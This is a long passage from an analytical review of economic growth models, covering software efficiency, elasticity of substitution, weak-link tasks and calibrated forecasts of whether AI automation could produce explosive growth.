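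The highest rates are also the least suitable for this purpose, because they describe how fast developers catch up with an ability that someone has already demonstrated. If the first company to reach it used computing wastefully, the next one will seem to have made great progress. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. Treated as a monthly rate, that fivefold improvement would compound to a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, in a year.

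Catching up is easier still when a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it imitated and needed 3% of the computation. Distillation does not by itself produce a more capable model, because someone has to train the large one first. It does make AI cheaper to run, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, attributes most of the recent fall in running costs to it. Three studies found costs halving every six to eight months, but the essay argues that they don't confirm each other, because two were about training and one was about running a model, and the fall in costs had a different cause in each.

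### Improvements that need larger training runs

Even if software progress is measured correctly, some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from spending. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart. If software efficiency grew 10-fold a year, it should have risen about a million-fold in that time, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Ho suggests two explanations: better training data, and innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

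The evidence for the second comes from experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If this trend holds up to 10^23 operations, a modern transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Most of this gain came from switching to the transformer and from better balancing the size of a model with the amount of training data.

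If that is typical, measured efficiency rises whenever companies train larger models, even if nobody discovers anything new. If larger runs account for half of a 10-fold annual improvement (in logarithms), research accounts for a 3.2-fold improvement, and r falls from 2.0 to 1.0. With a fixed stock of computers, the value to compare with the threshold is then 0.33.

The experiments covered runs of up to 10^18 operations, so the figure of 20,000 is an extrapolation to runs 100,000 times larger. They also left out improvements made after the main training run. Ho notes that AI systems became more capable over the year before the article appeared without much growth in training computation, which suggests that the gains came from better data. If AI systems can create that data themselves, this part of progress may not need larger runs. Ho concludes that a software explosion is less likely than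 it had seemed, though still possible.

### Capital's share in research

The examples for the whole economy have so far set γ, the share of research effort that comes from capital, at 0.1, a rough figure for research in general. But at OpenAI, computing alone takes 59% to 75% of research spending. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson studied computer vision and similarly found that deep learning research relies on capital considerably more than traditional research does. Deep learning, the use of large neural networks, is the basis of nearly all current AI.

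Using a spending share as an elasticity assumes competitive markets, as it does for α. That assumption may not hold here, because AI companies have been expanding so fast with investors' money. Still, an error large enough to bring 67% down to 10% seems unlikely.

A high γ hinders a software explosion when the stock of computers is fixed, but it makes an explosion in the whole economy more likely, because the condition for that is rγ > 1 − α. If scientists in every field relied on computing as heavily as OpenAI does, γ would rise from 0.1 to 0.67, which is equivalent to automating about 63% of the research tasks that people do now.

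With r at 0.32 and labour's elasticity at 0.6, this change would raise the loop gain from 0.05 to 0.36. Growth would still not explode unless r also rose to about 0.9. Computing has values of r that high, but growth would explode only if the rest of the economy had them too or got most of its productivity growth from computing.

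## How easily machines substitute for labour

Nearly all the thresholds so far assume a Cobb-Douglas function, which fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1, both between capital and labour and between the tasks that people and machines divide. Most estimates of this elasticity are below 1. In that case, an input that stops growing eventually stops total output from growing, however plentiful everything else becomes, so having machines do 90% of all work would not be enough for explosive growth.

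### What changes when the elasticity is below 1

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which firms increase machines per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using machines. If σ is 0.5, a 10% rise in relative wages leads to about 5% more machines per worker. The relative price of labour rises by more than its relative quantity falls, so labour's share of income goes up. If σ is 1, the two changes cancel and the shares stay constant, and if σ is above 1, labour's share falls.

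The constant-elasticity production function allows any value of σ:

Y = [a K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With capital, labour and output all set to 1 today, a is capital's current share of income. The formula becomes simple when σ is 0.5 and a is 0.4:

Y = 1 / (0.4/K + 0.6/L)

Doubling capital cuts the first term to 0.2 and raises output to 1/0.8, or 1.25. Infinite capital removes the first term, but the second is still 0.6, so output cannot exceed 1.67. The next table gives output for several values of σ, with labour fixed at 1.

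| Capital | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.56 | 2.51 | 2.86 |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 1.67 | 15.8 | 51 |
| Unlimited | 1.24 | 1.67 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Doubling capital has a similar effect in every column, so the Cobb-Douglas function is often good enough for ordinary purposes. But it is unreliable for predicting what happens when the number of machines increases a thousandfold.

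A low σ also raises the threshold for an explosion from automated research. With σ at 0.5 and ten times as much capital, labour's share of income would be 94% and α would be 0.06. As capital becomes abundant, α approaches zero, so the condition rγ > 1 − α approaches rγ > 1. Even if machines did all the research (γ = 1), r would have to exceed 1. Spending-based estimates of r for the US economy are 0.25 to 0.36.

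### Estimates for capital and labour

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1, but correcting for publication bias lowered it to 0.5. A correction of that size is normal in economics. *Conventional wisdom, meta-analysis, and research revision in economics* (Gechert, Mey and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 24 meta-analyses, including this one, and found that corrections typically shrink an effect by 45% to 60%.

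When Gechert and colleagues gave more weight to the studies they considered better designed, the figure fell to 0.3, with a 95% interval whose upper end is 0.6. They acknowledge that "better designed" is partly a matter of taste. They say they could reach 0.3 just by preferring studies that compare industries rather than countries and that use information about the cost of capital as well as wages.

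Both preferences make sense given how economists estimate σ. A common method makes the same assumption about competitive hiring as the estimates from income shares, which implies

log(Y/L) = constant + σ log(wage) + (1−σ) log(efficiency of labour)

A regression of output per worker on wages should therefore have a slope of σ. But nobody observes the efficiency of labour directly. Over time, better technology raises wages and output per worker by about the same percentage, so a regression that omits efficiency will have a slope near 1 even if σ is 0.3. Comparisons between rich and poor countries have the same problem. The cost of capital has no comparable upward trend, and industries within one country differ less in technology than countries do.

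This is probably not the whole explanation, because Gechert and colleagues found that a study's assumptions about technical change made little systematic difference to its result. Whether the study fixed a base year mattered more. The number a has a clear meaning only relative to a base year, and studies that fix one report elasticities about 0.3 lower on average.

The best-known case for a σ above 1 comes from Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), who argued that labour's share of income had fallen around the world because investment goods had become cheaper. If σ is 1.25, a 10% fall in the price of capital leads firms to use about 12.5% more of it per worker, so they spend more on capital relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, they use only about 5% more, and labour's share rises. The explanation therefore works only if σ exceeds 1. According to Gechert and colleagues, Glover and Short later traced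 the high estimate to biases in the method. Offshoring, automation and the growing dominance of large firms could all have lowered labour's share even with σ below 1.

Even a σ of 1.25 would not make growth explode soon. As capital accumulated, output per unit of capital would fall until it levelled off at about 1% of today's value. If capital is worth 2.5 years of output and wears out at 5% a year, and people invest a fifth of their income, productivity would have to rise about 60-fold before capital could keep growing by itself with a constant workforce. If productivity grew 1% a year, that would take about 400 years.

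Recent estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are mostly below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval (2021) and 0.4 to 0.5 from Young (2025). It also notes that the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If computing substituted easily for other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheaper.

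### Researchers and computing power

Research may have a different σ from production. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk found that capital and labour are complements in US research too, with a σ below 1. For AI companies, the important σ is between researchers and computing power for experiments. The previous section's condition for self-improving software with a fixed stock of computers, (1 − γ) r > 1, assumed that this σ is 1. If it is above 1, enough AI researchers can make up for the lack of additional computers, and the condition relaxes to r > 1. If it is below 1, the computers limit research effort and progress eventually slows at any r, as long as ideas get harder to find. At an r of 1.6, the value implied by software that improves 6-fold a year, progress could accelerate only if σ were above 1.

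Whitfill and Wu estimated σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, researchers and computing power are substitutes. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. In an early version of the analysis, the estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

Their other model assumes that researchers learn mainly from experiments near the size of the largest existing systems. Those systems grew faster than computing became cheaper, so the experiments became more expensive. For example, if a calculation costs a tenth as much but an experiment needs 1,000 times as many, the experiment costs 100 times as much. The companies did not replace these experiments with staff, so under this model the two inputs are complements. In the early version, the estimate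 of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, so the best reading is that σ is close to zero.

The companies' purchases are the same in both models, but the models differ on whether the relevant price fell or rose. That depends on how much researchers can learn about a large system from a small experiment. Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second model, but their data provide only a weak test of it. Companies rarely publish how much computing they use for research, so the estimates assume that it is a constant multiple of what they use for training. This makes the number of large experiments nearly constant, so the estimates would show little response to prices even if companies did respond to them.

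A fixed stock of computers may also be less of a limit than it seems, because more efficient software lets the same computers run more experiments. If every doubling of efficiency doubled both the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments, r > 1 would be sufficient whatever the value of σ. This argument fails if experiments have to grow along with the largest systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other possible shortages, including computing power for training, data, and human labour for tasks AI cannot do.

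### Weak links

In Jones and Tonetti's model, production always requires the same set of tasks, such as tilling the soil and planting the seed. A machine can fully replace a person in any one task once it is good enough, and firms use whichever is cheaper. But the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, so the scarcest tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, limit total output.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is set to 0.3. When wages rise, firms use more machines for the tasks machines already do, and they also give machines new tasks. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour include both responses, so they give an upper limit for σ.

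With weak links, even perfect machines can have modest effects. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinitely productive machines that do half of all labour, worth a third of GDP, which they think of as the automation of all cognitive work. This would raise GDP by 50% if σ is 0.5, and by just under 20% if σ is 0.3.

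These calculations assume that displaced workers remain idle. If those workers could do the remaining work as well as anyone else, the labour available for it would double. GDP would then double with σ at 0.5 and rise by nearly 50% with σ at 0.3. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the earlier, lower figures may be closer to the short-run effect.

### What past automation implies

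To measure the contribution of past automation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines did in each decade. No official statistics record this, so they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over an average of about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

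A firm replaces a worker with a machine once the machine is as cheap, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The benefit comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. They also estimate that if machines had improved just as quickly but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened. Machines would have kept getting better at the third of tasks they already did, but this would soon have made little difference to productivity overall.

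This result relies heavily on ChatGPT's answers, which the paper calls a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation were half as high as those answers imply, the gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method could no longer show that automation mattered much. The result is less sensitive to σ. Lowering σ to 0.1 reduces the lost growth from 87% to 57%.

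Jones and Tonetti's projections add research that improves the machines, with an r of one third. If machines continue to improve at their historical rate, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The figure was 19% in their January 2026 version and 15% in Jones's slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

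If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines eventually take over every task. In the May slides, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Since σ is the same in the slow and fast scenarios, most of the difference between them comes from how quickly machines improve and take over tasks.

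The slow scenario is also closer to an explosion than its growth rates suggest. Jones and Tonetti calculate a loop gain of 0.95, which would eventually produce growth of 19% a year with a population growing at 1%, though the economy takes far more than a century to get there. A rough version of their formula is

loop gain ≈ [people's productivity growth + automation rate/(1−σ)] / output growth

With their values, including σ = 0.30, the loop gain is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or 0.98. If σ were above 0.32 and the other values stayed the same, the loop gain would exceed 1 and growth would explode. No existing estimate of σ is precise enough to distinguish 0.30 from 0.32.

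### How fast automation has to be

The projections show that growth can explode with σ below 1 if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues worked out how fast it has to shrink. Suppose machines do a fraction f of the tasks, people do the rest, and each group spreads itself evenly over its own tasks. When AI labour is abundant, the combined labour of people and machines is close to a ceiling of

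L / (1−f)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is human labour. With σ at 0.5, halving the share left to people quadruples the ceiling, because there are twice as many people for each remaining task and half as many tasks in short supply.

AI labour stays useful as it grows only if the ceiling rises at least as fast. Since a 1% fall in the share left to people raises the ceiling by 1/(1−σ)%, that share must shrink at least (1−σ) times as fast as AI labour grows relative to human labour. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues conclude that the thresholds derived with σ = 1 still hold if automation keeps up this pace. The next table shows how much of the original share can remain with people after AI labour has grown by a given amount.

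| Growth in AI labour relative to human labour | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 62% | 71% | 87% |
| 10-fold | 20% | 32% | 63% |
| 1,000-fold | 0.8% | 3.2% | 25% |

If AI labour doubled every year and σ were 0.3, the share of tasks left to people would have to fall by 38% a year to keep people from becoming the bottleneck. In Jones and Tonetti's data, that share fell by 1.7% a year for private business and 4.2% for the computer industry. At those rates, AI labour could outgrow human labour by only about 2.4% a year in private business, or 6% in the computer industry, before people became the bottleneck. Any more AI workers would add little, and the combined labour input would grow only as fast as the ceiling set by the tasks left to people.

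Past automation may be a poor guide to this pace, because the same progress that makes AI cheaper to run can also extend what it can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these two effects on AI research separately. In the model, a technical advance increases the research that a given stock of computers can do and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. By the rule above, with σ at 0.5, each 1% gain in efficiency must come with a fall of at least 0.5% in the human-only share. Running more copies of an AI system that cannot carry out a laboratory experiment does not reduce that share, however cheap the copies are.

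### Tasks that machines never take over

If the share of tasks done by people stops falling before it reaches zero, output has a ceiling that only better human performance or general improvements in productivity can raise. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at the remaining tasks by 0.5% a year, and growth in their model eventually falls to that rate. Their examples of work that people may do for decades include running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building.

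The ceiling could still be far above today's output. In 2023 people did 19% of tasks by ChatGPT's count and earned 58% of private business income. If people did only 5% of tasks, with unlimited machines for the rest and all workers free to move, output could rise about 8.5-fold if σ is 0.3 and 25-fold if it is 0.5. Growth of 30% a year would take roughly 8 or 12 years to produce those increases. A small set of permanently human tasks therefore rules out an explosion in the strict sense, but not a decade of growth above Davidson's 30% benchmark.

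In the slow scenario, it makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over all tasks or all but 3%. The two paths differ noticeably only when the economy comes close to the limit.

Which tasks still need people also matters. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without human labour, while consumer goods still require it. The stock of machines can then grow rapidly even if a low σ holds back consumption. Bayesian Investor relies on a similar distinction in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti. Professional sport and care for dementia patients might stay human, but building more factories requires neither.

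### Whether past estimates apply to AI

Existing estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are based on machines that took over some tasks and left others to people. An AI system that could do an entire job would be more like an extra worker. Its elasticity of substitution with a human in that job would be very high, though both would still need equipment.

A model in Trammell and Korinek's review shows how past data could fail to predict such a change. Firms can use capital either as equipment or as robots that replace workers completely. While wages are low, nobody builds the robots, so an economist would find only the ordinary relationship between equipment and labour. Suppose a robot that does one person's work costs $1 million and α is 0.4. Robots become worthwhile once equipment per worker passes about $670,000. From then on, capital and labour are perfect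 substitutes at the margin, which no earlier estimate of σ would have predicted. Rising wages would eventually bring the economy to that point even if robots never became cheaper.

The elasticity may also depend on how widely people use a system. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, stress that automating a task with AI often has a fixed cost, such as the cost of training a model. If training a system to inspect parts costs $1 million, and each inspection then costs 1 cent compared with 10 cents for a person, the system pays for itself only after about 11 million inspections, so only a large manufacturer would replace its inspectors. A general-purpose system that needed little training for each new task would avoid much of this fixed cost, which could make substitution much easier than in the past.

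However, few jobs consist of a single task. Jones points out that there are more radiologists today than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, and that their pay is higher. Reading scans is only part of their job. Jones also cites self-driving cars as an example of gradual change, since DARPA, a US military research agency, ran a race for driverless vehicles in 2005, more than 20 years ago.

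Research has similar bottlenecks. In a talk transcribed by the San Francisco Fed (*Benjamin F. Jones*, 2026), the economist Benjamin Jones describes a DeepMind system that proposed ten times as many stable materials as scientists previously knew. Someone still has to find out whether each one is useful, so the number of proposals is weak evidence of how much faster materials research will advance.

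*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to weak links. But Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 without disputing that σ is low. That forecast assumes that robots will be capable of general human labour by about 2030. σ between tasks would then matter little, because most of the remaining weak links would not be human. The forecast extrapolates from rapid progress on computer-based tasks to physical tasks, for which there is much less evidence.

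If machines did every task, investment could go to whichever task was scarcest, so a low σ between tasks would not stop growth from accelerating. As explained earlier, a low σ between machines and natural resources could still stop it, but Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources' share of income has not risen appreciably, so this limit does not yet seem close.

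## What calibrated models conclude about AI and explosive growth

Economists calibrate a model by setting its parameters to values from data or earlier studies and working out what they imply. Four calibrations of AI's effect on growth use many of the same estimates, but their results differ widely. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, conclude that a growth explosion is not imminent. Davidson and colleagues simulate one that arrives within six years.

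| Calibration | r | Share of people's tasks that machines take over | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2021) | 0.33 | 58% for an explosion | More than a 10% chance of 30% growth this century |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (revised 2024) | 0.32 | All, or 90% in one case | About even odds by the end of the century |
| Almeida and colleagues (2024) | 0.26 in general research, 2 in AI research | Not in the model | Explosion not imminent |
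| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | 0.32 in general research, 1 in software, 5 in hardware | All of software research and 5% elsewhere | Explosion within six years |

The values of r for general research hardly differ across the models. Most of the disagreement about explosive growth comes from which feedback loops each model includes and how much work machines do in it.

### One kind of technology

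Davidson sets λ to 1 and β to 3, so r is 0.33, and assumes that capital's share is 0.4 in both production and research. Explosive growth requires rγ > 1 − α, and today's economy is far from meeting that condition, since rγ is 0.13 and 1 − α is 0.6. If automation raises capital's share equally in both sectors, growth becomes explosive once the share passes 0.75. It reaches that level when machines take over 58% of the tasks people do now.

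Davidson considers this unlikely in the next couple of decades but possible by 2100, and notes that capital's share has risen by 5% in 20 years. Even if that means 5 percentage points, the remaining 35 points would take 140 years at that pace. Capital's share could therefore reach the threshold this century only if AI speeds up automation. Full automation would easily meet the condition. If land and other fixed factors earn 10% of income, its left side is 0.30 and its right side is 0.10.

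Davidson also considers a model in which research effort is a constant share of output. In this model, growth explodes without further automation if r exceeds 0.6, so the result for today's economy depends on the period used to estimate r. Roodman's method gives an r of 1.25 with data since 10,000 BCE and 0.43 with data since 1000 AD, while the US data of Bloom and colleagues give 0.25. If r were 1.25, growth should have kept accelerating over the past 120 years, but it did not. Davidson suggests that estimates from the oldest data may include one-off gains, such as better institutions, in the returns to research.

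Erdil and Besiroglu use almost the same r and also find that full automation would lead to an explosion. But they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. Davidson's figure of more than 10% is the product of a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a more than one-third chance that it then produces 30% growth. Their odds therefore differ from his because of judgements about AI progress and bottlenecks, which estimates of r cannot settle. The forecasts Davidson consulted put the chance of human-level AI by 2080 at between 15% and 70%, and all of them predate ChatGPT.

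Economists who forecast growth were far more sceptical. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. However, the survey showed them growth rates only since 1900 and did not mention the possibility of advanced AI.

### Fast growth without faster discovery

Erdil and Besiroglu also make two arguments that do not depend on r. The first supposes that productivity never improves but that AI can do any job. Output then grows as fast as the economy can build AI workers and their equipment. With a labour elasticity of 0.7 and US figures for capital and employment, growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker is below

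$150,000 × i^(10/7)

where i is the share of output that people invest. If they invest 20%, the limit is about $15,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the actual cost is also $15,000. They assume that an AI worker needs 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate for the human brain, and use the chip prices of the time. If the brain's work requires ten times as much computation, the cost is $150,000, and the economy would have to invest its entire output. Cheaper chips could make up for that, since their price was halving about every 2.5 years, or falling tenfold in a little over eight years.

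The calculation leaves out the cost of giving AI workers robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial robot costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the total cost per worker would be $115,000, and the economy would have to invest 83% of its output to grow by 30% a year. The argument is therefore much stronger for office work than for construction or nursing. The calculation also leaves out depreciation. If the machines wore out at 30% a year, the economy would have to invest 40% of its output instead of 20%.

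The second argument allows for tasks that machines never take over. Suppose machines do 90% of tasks with unlimited capacity, and all workers move to the remaining 10%. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output rises 100-fold. Growth would average more than 30% a year if the transition took less than about 18 years, but only 12% if it took 40. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is the slowest plausible transition. They add that most of the growth would come near the end, when machines take over the last bottlenecks.

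In these models, less favourable values could prevent explosive growth. If people still do 25% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one third, output rises only eightfold. People might keep that many tasks if AI systems were too unreliable to work without supervision, so that people had to keep making the important decisions.

### Knife edges and missing precedents

The economist Samuel Hammond disputes these results in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), which responds to the first version of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper. Hammond sees explosive growth as a trivial consequence of a knife-edge assumption. In the simplest AK model, growth is constant only if α is exactly 1. It fades if α is slightly lower and explodes if α is slightly higher.

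This is a good objection to models of constant growth but a weak one to Erdil and Besiroglu's model, which produces explosive growth whenever returns to accumulable inputs are above 0.68, not only at one exact value.

Hammond has more serious doubts about r, which he expects to fall from 0.32 towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. He cites Thomas Philippon's finding that US productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that this amount has changed only once in 130 years. If productivity grows linearly while research effort grows exponentially, r falls towards zero. But Hammond expects AI to raise the annual gain in productivity, as electricity did. He foresees a possibly dramatic but temporary acceleration, and struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30%.

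Hammond also argues that an economy needs useful products, not academic findings. The r of 0.32 already allows for this because it comes from measured productivity. He doubts that demand could keep up, since even the richest people have only 24 hours a day to consume. That would limit growth in consumption more than growth in the number of machines.

In a review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones also called 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise is conceivable. Jones replied that the ratio depends on the starting period. Starting from 0.03%, growth rose 100-fold, which by the same logic would make 300% growth conceivable. Growth rose by about 3 percentage points in either case, and it has never risen by anything close to the further 27 points needed to reach 30%.

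Jones also stressed that growth of 30% a year would raise income about 700-fold in 25 years, whereas US income per person today is about 100 times the level needed to survive. Such growth would make most existing equipment and many skills obsolete, and their owners would resist the change. More machines would not always help either. For example, adding self-driving cars does not get anyone to their destination faster, because faster travel would take new kinds of vehicle.

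Davidson answered that average income could rise greatly with goods that already exist. If everyone in the world consumed as much as people who spend $1 million a year, average income would rise about 100-fold, which would take 18 years at 30% annual growth. This is a fair reply about technology, but some of what rich people buy is scarce by nature, such as homes in the best locations and other people's time.

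Erdil and Besiroglu use history to estimate the chance that a new bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the agricultural era, and one bottleneck, population growth, appeared in that time. A simple statistical rule applied to this record gives a 40% chance. They think the true chance is lower, partly because the available land and sunlight would allow output to grow at least 100-fold.

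### AI as a research tool

Almeida and colleagues model AI as knowledge that makes human researchers more productive. Let A be general technology, S the stock of AI algorithms, and R_A and R_S the numbers of people working on each. Then

growth rate of A = (S R_A)^λ / A^(β_A)

growth rate of S = (A R_S)^λ / S^(β_S)

Better algorithms (S) speed up general research, and better general technology (A) speeds up research on algorithms. A 1% rise in A eventually raises S by r_S%, which raises A by a further r_A × r_S%. Growth settles at a steady rate if the loop gain, r_A × r_S, is below 1.

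They simulate five scenarios, all with λ at 0.8:

| Scenario | β_A | β_S | Growth in the number of researchers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1% a year | Growth of 1.6% in A and 5.2% in S |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.4 | −1% a year | Growth of −1.6% in A and −5.2% in S |
| 3 | 3.1 | −0.4 | −1% a year | Explosion from nearly all starting points |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 1% a year | Explosion |
| 5 | −1 | −2 | −1% a year | Explosion |

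In the first scenario, r_A is 0.26 and r_S is 2, so the loop gain is 0.52. The negative growth rates in the second scenario cannot be right, because the right-hand sides of both equations are always positive. If the number of researchers fell every year, growth would fall towards zero, but knowledge would not shrink.

Almeida and colleagues regard the explosive scenarios as unlikely because they require that discoveries make later ones easier. However, the first scenario is closer to an explosion than it looks. It uses a β_S of 0.4, which is an estimate for the semiconductor industry, but the estimate from chip density is about 0.2. Using 0.2 instead doubles r_S to 4 and raises the loop gain to 1.03.

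The choice of λ also matters. Bloom and colleagues estimated β assuming that λ is 1, so combining their values with a λ of 0.8 makes r too low. With λ at 1, the loop gain is 0.8 if β_S is 0.4 and 1.6 if it is 0.2. Another set of estimates, with λ at 0.1 and β at 0.2 and 0.14, gives a loop gain of 0.36. The evidence is therefore consistent with either outcome, even in this model.

The model also has no automation share. People do all the research with better tools, and higher output does not fund more research. Almeida and colleagues set aside machines that could replace all labour, which they described in January 2024 as science fiction. Their conclusion therefore applies to AI as a research tool and has little bearing on AI that takes over researchers' jobs. In another of their models, AI is still a tool but raises λ itself, and growth then accelerates without limit whenever the number of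 researchers is growing.

*Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, summarises this work and mentions estimates that conflict with those of Bloom and colleagues. Klüppel and Knott estimate the spillover exponent φ at between 1.02 and 1.24, so ideas are becoming easier to find. But they also estimate λ at −0.1, which means that adding researchers slows discovery. If both estimates applied to AI, growth would explode without extra researchers, and millions of AI researchers would only delay it. Klüppel and Knott attribute the negative λ to problems in how firms organise research, which might not affect AI researchers.

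### Several research sectors

Davidson and colleagues model research as a network in which progress in one sector helps research in others. Let f_Y, f_S, f_H and f_A be the shares of people's tasks that machines take over in production, software research, hardware research and all other research. The returns to research effort in the three research sectors are r_S, r_H and r_A. Growth explodes if

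f_Y + r_S f_S + r_H f_H + f_A r_A/(1 − α) > 1

The left side is again a loop gain. AI labour depends on software efficiency, chip quality and the number of chips. A 1% increase in AI labour raises software research effort by f_S%, which eventually makes software r_S f_S% more efficient. In the same way, chips become r_H f_H% better. Output rises by f_Y% directly and by f_A r_A/(1 − α)% through general research, and the extra output buys more chips. If these effects add up to more than 1%, each round of the loop is larger than the last.

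Davidson and colleagues set r_S to 1, r_H to 5, r_A to 0.32 and labour's share to 0.6. The condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5 f_H + 0.53 f_A > 1

and the thresholds are:

| Where machines take over tasks | Share needed for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Equally in all four sectors | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% |
| Software research alone | About 100% |

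The 13% threshold is far below the 65% in the second section, although r_A is the same, because the earlier model left out improvements in software and chips. Without those two terms, the new condition also gives 65%. Including improvements in software lowers the threshold to 39%, and also including improvements in chips lowers it to 13%.

Hardware has such a large effect because chip density historically grew much faster than research effort, by 35% a year compared with 6.8%. If better chips run proportionally more AI workers, a constant number of chips supplies 35% more AI labour every year. If AI workers do a fifth of chip research, this raises total research effort by 7% a year, which is enough to keep chip density growing at the same rate without hiring more people.

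In the simulation, machines do all software research and 5% of the work in the other three sectors. Full automation of software research brings the loop gain to 1, and partial automation of the other sectors raises it to 1.33. Growth becomes infinite within six years. This result does not depend on any single estimate. The loop gain is still 1.15 if r_S is 0.825, as for the chess program Stockfish, and 1.13 if r_H is 1. If both values are this low, it is 0.95 and there is no explosion.

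### How much depends on hardware

The next table changes the estimates one or more at a time.

| Change | All sectors equally | Software and hardware research | Hardware research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| r_A = 0.25 and r_S = 0.825 | 14% | 17% | 20% |
| r_A = 1.08 | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| r_S = 2 | 12% | 14% | 20% |
| r_H = 2.5 | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| r_H = 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |
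| r_H = 0 | 39% | 100% | Never |
| All three values of r halved | 23% | 33% | 40% |

The value of r_A, which most of the research on growth regressions tries to estimate, has very little effect on the threshold. Even an r_A of 0.14, the figure from the meta-analysis of research spending, gives a threshold of 14%. Lowering r_H from 5 to 1 doubles the threshold to 28%. The low threshold therefore depends largely on a single estimate of r_H, which comes from one measure of progress in one industry.

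That estimate could be too high or too low. As the section on computing explained, r_H would be 2.5 if useful computing power grew half as fast as chip density, but above 5 if Guzey and colleagues are right. r_H would fall to zero if chips stopped improving.

Chip designers had better computers every year, so some of the progress that the estimate credits to extra researchers may have come from computing power. Suppose computing supplied a fifth of research effort and grew as fast as chip density. Research effort then grew by 12.4% a year instead of 6.8%, and r_H falls to 2.8. But better chips then already speed up chip research, so part of the feedback loop exists without any AI researchers. This offsets the lower r_H, and the threshold for automating hardware research alone stays at about 20%.

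Software research also needs computing power for experiments, but the term r_S f_S includes only labour. If computing supplies 67% of the effort, as the spending figures for OpenAI suggest, fully automating software research no longer brings the loop gain to 1. Machines would also have to take over about 6% of tasks in the other sectors, slightly more than the 5% in the simulation.

Growth can still accelerate slowly after passing the threshold. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, the growth rate of chip density is proportional to density raised to the power f_H − 0.2, where f_H is the share of chip research that machines do. Starting from growth of 35% a year, density becomes infinite after about 57 years if machines do 25% of the research, and after about ten years if they do 50%. Building new factories would add to these delays.

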